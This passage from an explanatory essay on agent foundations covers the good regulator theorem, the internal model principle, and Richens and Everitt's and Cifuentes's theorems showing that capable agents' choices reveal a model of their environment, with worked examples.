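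Altair told the critic that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims, but he didn't yet have one to check. When another reader, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, Altair replied that he wanted a theory with "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". This seems inconsistent with his statement that existing models don't show the phenomenon, unless agency comes in degrees and they show a little of it. His struct, which runs from 0 to 1, suggests that he sees it that way.

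Cole Wyeth gave an example of a possible test. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution, a theoretical ideal that gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. He reported that they were, though he called the evidence very loose.

The belief-state experiments support Altair's view that the concepts have to come first, since nobody would have looked for a fractal in a triangle without the mathematics of belief states. But they also show that testing such concepts doesn't require a powerful AI. Shai and colleagues needed only a small transformer and a process whose correct answer they could calculate. Altair could test a definition of struct in much the same way, before he has a theorem. He could take small programs that perform equally well, some with a planner and some without,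 and see whether he can tell them apart using the definition.

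## Causal models and the question whether agents need a model of the world

Published work links Altair's group, Dovetail, to ILIAD's causal incentives track. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, whom ILIAD announced as the track's leader, co-wrote two papers on what capable agents must have learned about their environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents that cope with changes to the environment, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that can pursue many different goals. Dovetail's fellows explained the first paper and extended the second. This shared research question doesn't show that the conference brought the two groups together, because the 2024 paper was publicly available six months before ILIAD.

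Dovetail also studied two older theorems on the same question, both of which come from the study of control.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. In the theorem, the outcome Z depends on the state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of Z, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the outcome, so a good regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

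Suppose S is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and Z is 0 if R equals S and 1 if it doesn't (Z = S xor R). A regulator that sees S perfectly can copy it, so Z is always 0 and has 0 bits of entropy. If the regulator misreads S 10% of the time, it can do no better than copy its reading. Z is then 1 in 10% of cases, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits. A regulator that sees nothing leaves Z as random as the coin, with 1 bit of entropy.

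The proof relies on the fact that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is never less than the average of their entropies. If a regulator sometimes responds to a state in one way and sometimes in another, at least one of those responses would do as well as the mixture if it were given every time. So there is always a best regulator whose response is a fixed function of S. Conant and Ashby called such a function a model of S.

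Researchers dispute whether this function deserves to be called a model, as Dovetail acknowledges in *Our Writings*, its list of posts. John Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that the function can be trivial, and Richens and Everitt agree. If Z depended only on R, a regulator that always output 0 would be perfect, and this constant would count as a model of S. The critics are right, because even in the coin example the regulator only has to pass on what it sees, which a piece of wire could do.

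Dovetail's fellows proved a version of the theorem for regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment, such as the one that misreads the coin. Such a regulator sees only a reading, and the argument about mixtures applies to the reading as it did to S. At least one best regulator responds to each reading in a fixed way, and it can treat two readings alike if they leave the same probabilities for S. This is closer to having a model, because a reading matters for the belief it supports, much as in computational mechanics. But the constant regulator still passes when the outcome doesn't depend on S.

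### The internal model principle

Control theorists also have an internal model principle, usually stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. A Dovetail fellow writes in *Our Writings* that every word of this statement needs a footnote.

The group studied a general version by Cai and Wonham. In it, the world moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, without any randomness. The environment is a part of the world that nothing else influences, and the controller is another part. Some states of the world count as good, such as those in which a chemical plant is at the right temperature. The theorem has three main assumptions:

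- **Feedback.** While the world is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.
- **Regulation.** The controller has already succeeded, so the world is in a good state whatever state the environment is in.
- **Observability.** Someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out which state the environment started in.

The controller therefore has its own rule for staying in step with the environment, without first receiving information about what the environment has done. It also has a different state for each state of the environment, so it needs at least as many states as the environment.

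For example, a target moves one square clockwise at each step around a ring of 12 squares. A pursuer stands still until the target lands on its square, then moves along with it. The good states are those in which they share a square. Once they do, the pursuer's next square depends only on its present one, and its position always indicates the target's. Observability rules out cruder controllers, such as one that alternates between "even" and "odd" in step with the target, because it couldn't tell square 2 from square 8.

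These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. A sticker on the target would satisfy all three, since it always shares the target's square and its next position depends only on its present one. By the theorem, the sticker would then have an internal model. The theorem also does not account for chance or explain how the controller came to succeed, and non-trivial examples are hard to construct.

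### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt replaced the regulator with an agent that decides under uncertainty. They describe its environment with a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment.

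Someone then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant. The intervention can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent gets no chance to retrain, but it is told which intervention took place. Having this information makes its task easier, so an agent that had to discover the change itself would need at least the same knowledge.

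If the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, an observer who knows its utility function can recover the causal network from its decisions. The recovered network includes every variable that influences the utility, even those the agent never sees. The main step of the proof is to adjust a lottery until the agent changes its decision.

Suppose an agent scores a point for taking an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one. It sees nothing before it decides, so it takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%. The observer tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will interfere with the weather. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. The observer raises q from zero, and the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375. The total chance must be 0.5 at that point, so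 p is 0.2.

The observer can find causes in the same way. Suppose the observer forces the barometer to read low whenever nobody makes it rain. If the agent still switches at 0.375, the barometer doesn't cause rain, even if it predicts rain well. When the observer forces the air pressure itself to be low, the agent takes the umbrella from the start and leaves it at home only once there is a 20% chance that someone will prevent the rain. So 0.8p = 0.5, and the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.625, which shows that pressure does affect rain. Richens and Everitt proved that enough queries of this kind recover the whole graph and all its probabilities.

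The result holds for "almost all" environments because a few are too finely balanced. If a variable changes only how widely the utility varies and never its average, the agent has no reason to react to it, so nothing about that variable can be learned from the agent's decisions. For agents that fall slightly short of the best expected utility, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that someone who has the causal network can work out the best decision after any intervention, for any utility that depends on those variables.

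Dovetail's fellows wrote a summary of the paper, followed by a post that goes through the proof in detail.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer interventions would reveal part of the network. An agent that always responds correctly to "what if someone did this?" can be expected to have causal knowledge, but it is more surprising that a single decision can reveal how hidden variables affect one another. The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment variables that affect the utility. This excludes most of what people call agents, such as a robot that moves things around, but Richens and Everitt think the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

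### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, the agent's actions do change its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes.

The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

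Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
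| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate can thus reveal as much as a perfect one, if it achieves that rate for goals about ten times as deep. In the last row, the error can be more than four times P. Even a perfect agent may therefore ignore rare events if its goals aren't deep enough.

The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. The observer sets a goal that involves trying an action ten times in the same state. The agent succeeds if it opens with one move and then gets a certain result at most k times, or if it opens with a different move and then gets that result more than k times. Its opening move shows which of these it thinks is more likely.

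If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two such results in ten tries is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 2 and on "at most k" when k is 3. The observer sees the switch at 3 out of 10 and estimates P as 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More tries narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Ten tries need a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each try.

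The argument doesn't work for agents that care only about the result of their next action. The paper proves that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To reach a state in one step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

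An agent of this kind needs less causal knowledge than the agents in the 2024 paper. If air pressure and the barometer always change in the same time step, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one causes the other to change. It would need to know this only if someone tampered with the barometer.

Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals "feels unnatural", because doing well at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This is a fair criticism of the proof, whose goals come close to requiring the agent to report P. Their own theorem requires only that a policy be optimal for one ordinary reward, and it recovers correspondingly less about the environment. *General agents contain world models* partly answers the objection, since its proof uses only a small set of fairly simple goals and its authors expect many other sets of tasks to work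 too.

### Cifuentes's extension

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions during his Dovetail fellowship.

An agent that randomises its choices can hedge between the two bets, so the observer has to look at which opening move it favours. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12. The failure rate also has to be below one half. An agent that flipped a coin for its opening move and then played well would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every bet, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

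Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime. A fast randomised test needs only well-known facts about modular arithmetic, while the corresponding deterministic test relies on deeper theory. Similarly, an agent that randomises may need to understand less about its task, though his theorem shows it must still learn something about its environment.

The result for partly hidden environments is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. The agent only has to get its opening move, a bet, right. After that, it can do as well as possible by acting at random, since it will eventually pass through the right state as often as it needs to. He notes that the agent might not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred to what it observes,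 and that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to be quick. The extension therefore depends even more than the original on goals about the hidden probabilities.

He also simplified the goals. Instead of counting results, the observer can ask the agent to choose between getting a result several times in a row and avoiding it several times in a row. Suppose a perfect agent would rather avoid the result seven times in a row than get it once, but would rather get it once than avoid it eight times in a row. Then P lies between about 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks faster in this version than in the original, in proportion to 1/n apart from a logarithmic factor.

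Others are continuing this work. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* listed a talk for 7 February 2026 by another fellow, Winter Cross, called "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", whose title is closer to Altair's own question. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) thanks Scott Garrabrant, one of ILIAD's announced speakers, for discussions. ARIA funded one of its authors as well as Cifuentes's work.

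### Recoverable models and stored models

These theorems show that an observer can calculate a model of the environment from an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent stores the model in a separate part or consults one when it plans. *General agents contain world models* says that it proves that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it makes no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

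They claim more than that the agent behaves as if it had a model. Older theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not be true. The 2025 theorem recovers the real probabilities to within a known error. They add that a network's activations determine its policy, so whatever the policy encodes must also be in the activations. That is correct, but it shows only that the information is somewhere in the network, not what form it takes.

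A lookup table shows that this settles little. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the observer has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 50 bets on each, a table of the agent's opening moves takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Each row of 50 answers switches once from "more than k" to "at most k", and the position of the switch gives the probability. The table therefore stores a model, but it has no mechanism for using those probabilities to pursue a new goal, which is what Altair wants a world model for.

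An agent can also store a good model without revealing it. If it plans badly, it will lose bets that its model could have won, and the observer will underestimate what it knows. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and notes that researchers who examine the agent's activations might still find the model. It also shows that its method would recover the agent's own beliefs, true or not, if the agent's choices were nearly optimal given those beliefs, though this assumes that the agent has a model.

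Changing the inside of a system gives better evidence that it stores a model. Richens and Everitt describe a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The 2025 paper warns that such tests risk circular reasoning, because anyone who assumes that an agent will respond sensibly to interventions has already assumed that it has a causal model. This is a good objection to assuming the response, but it has less force when researchers make the change and observe what happens, as they did with Othello.

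In both papers, the agent also already knows which environment it is in, whereas Altair's policies start without knowing this. In the 2025 proof, the observer learns everything from the agent's opening moves, but a general learner in an unfamiliar world would lose many of these bets at first.

But an observer could let the agent learn for a while before offering the bets. If the agent then did well on them, the 2025 theorem would apply to its behaviour from that point on. Its program would be the same in every environment, so its memory would have to contain the information that distinguishes this environment from the others. This is a modest conclusion about structure, since, like Nayebi's result, it would hold even if the memory were just a log of everything the agent had seen.
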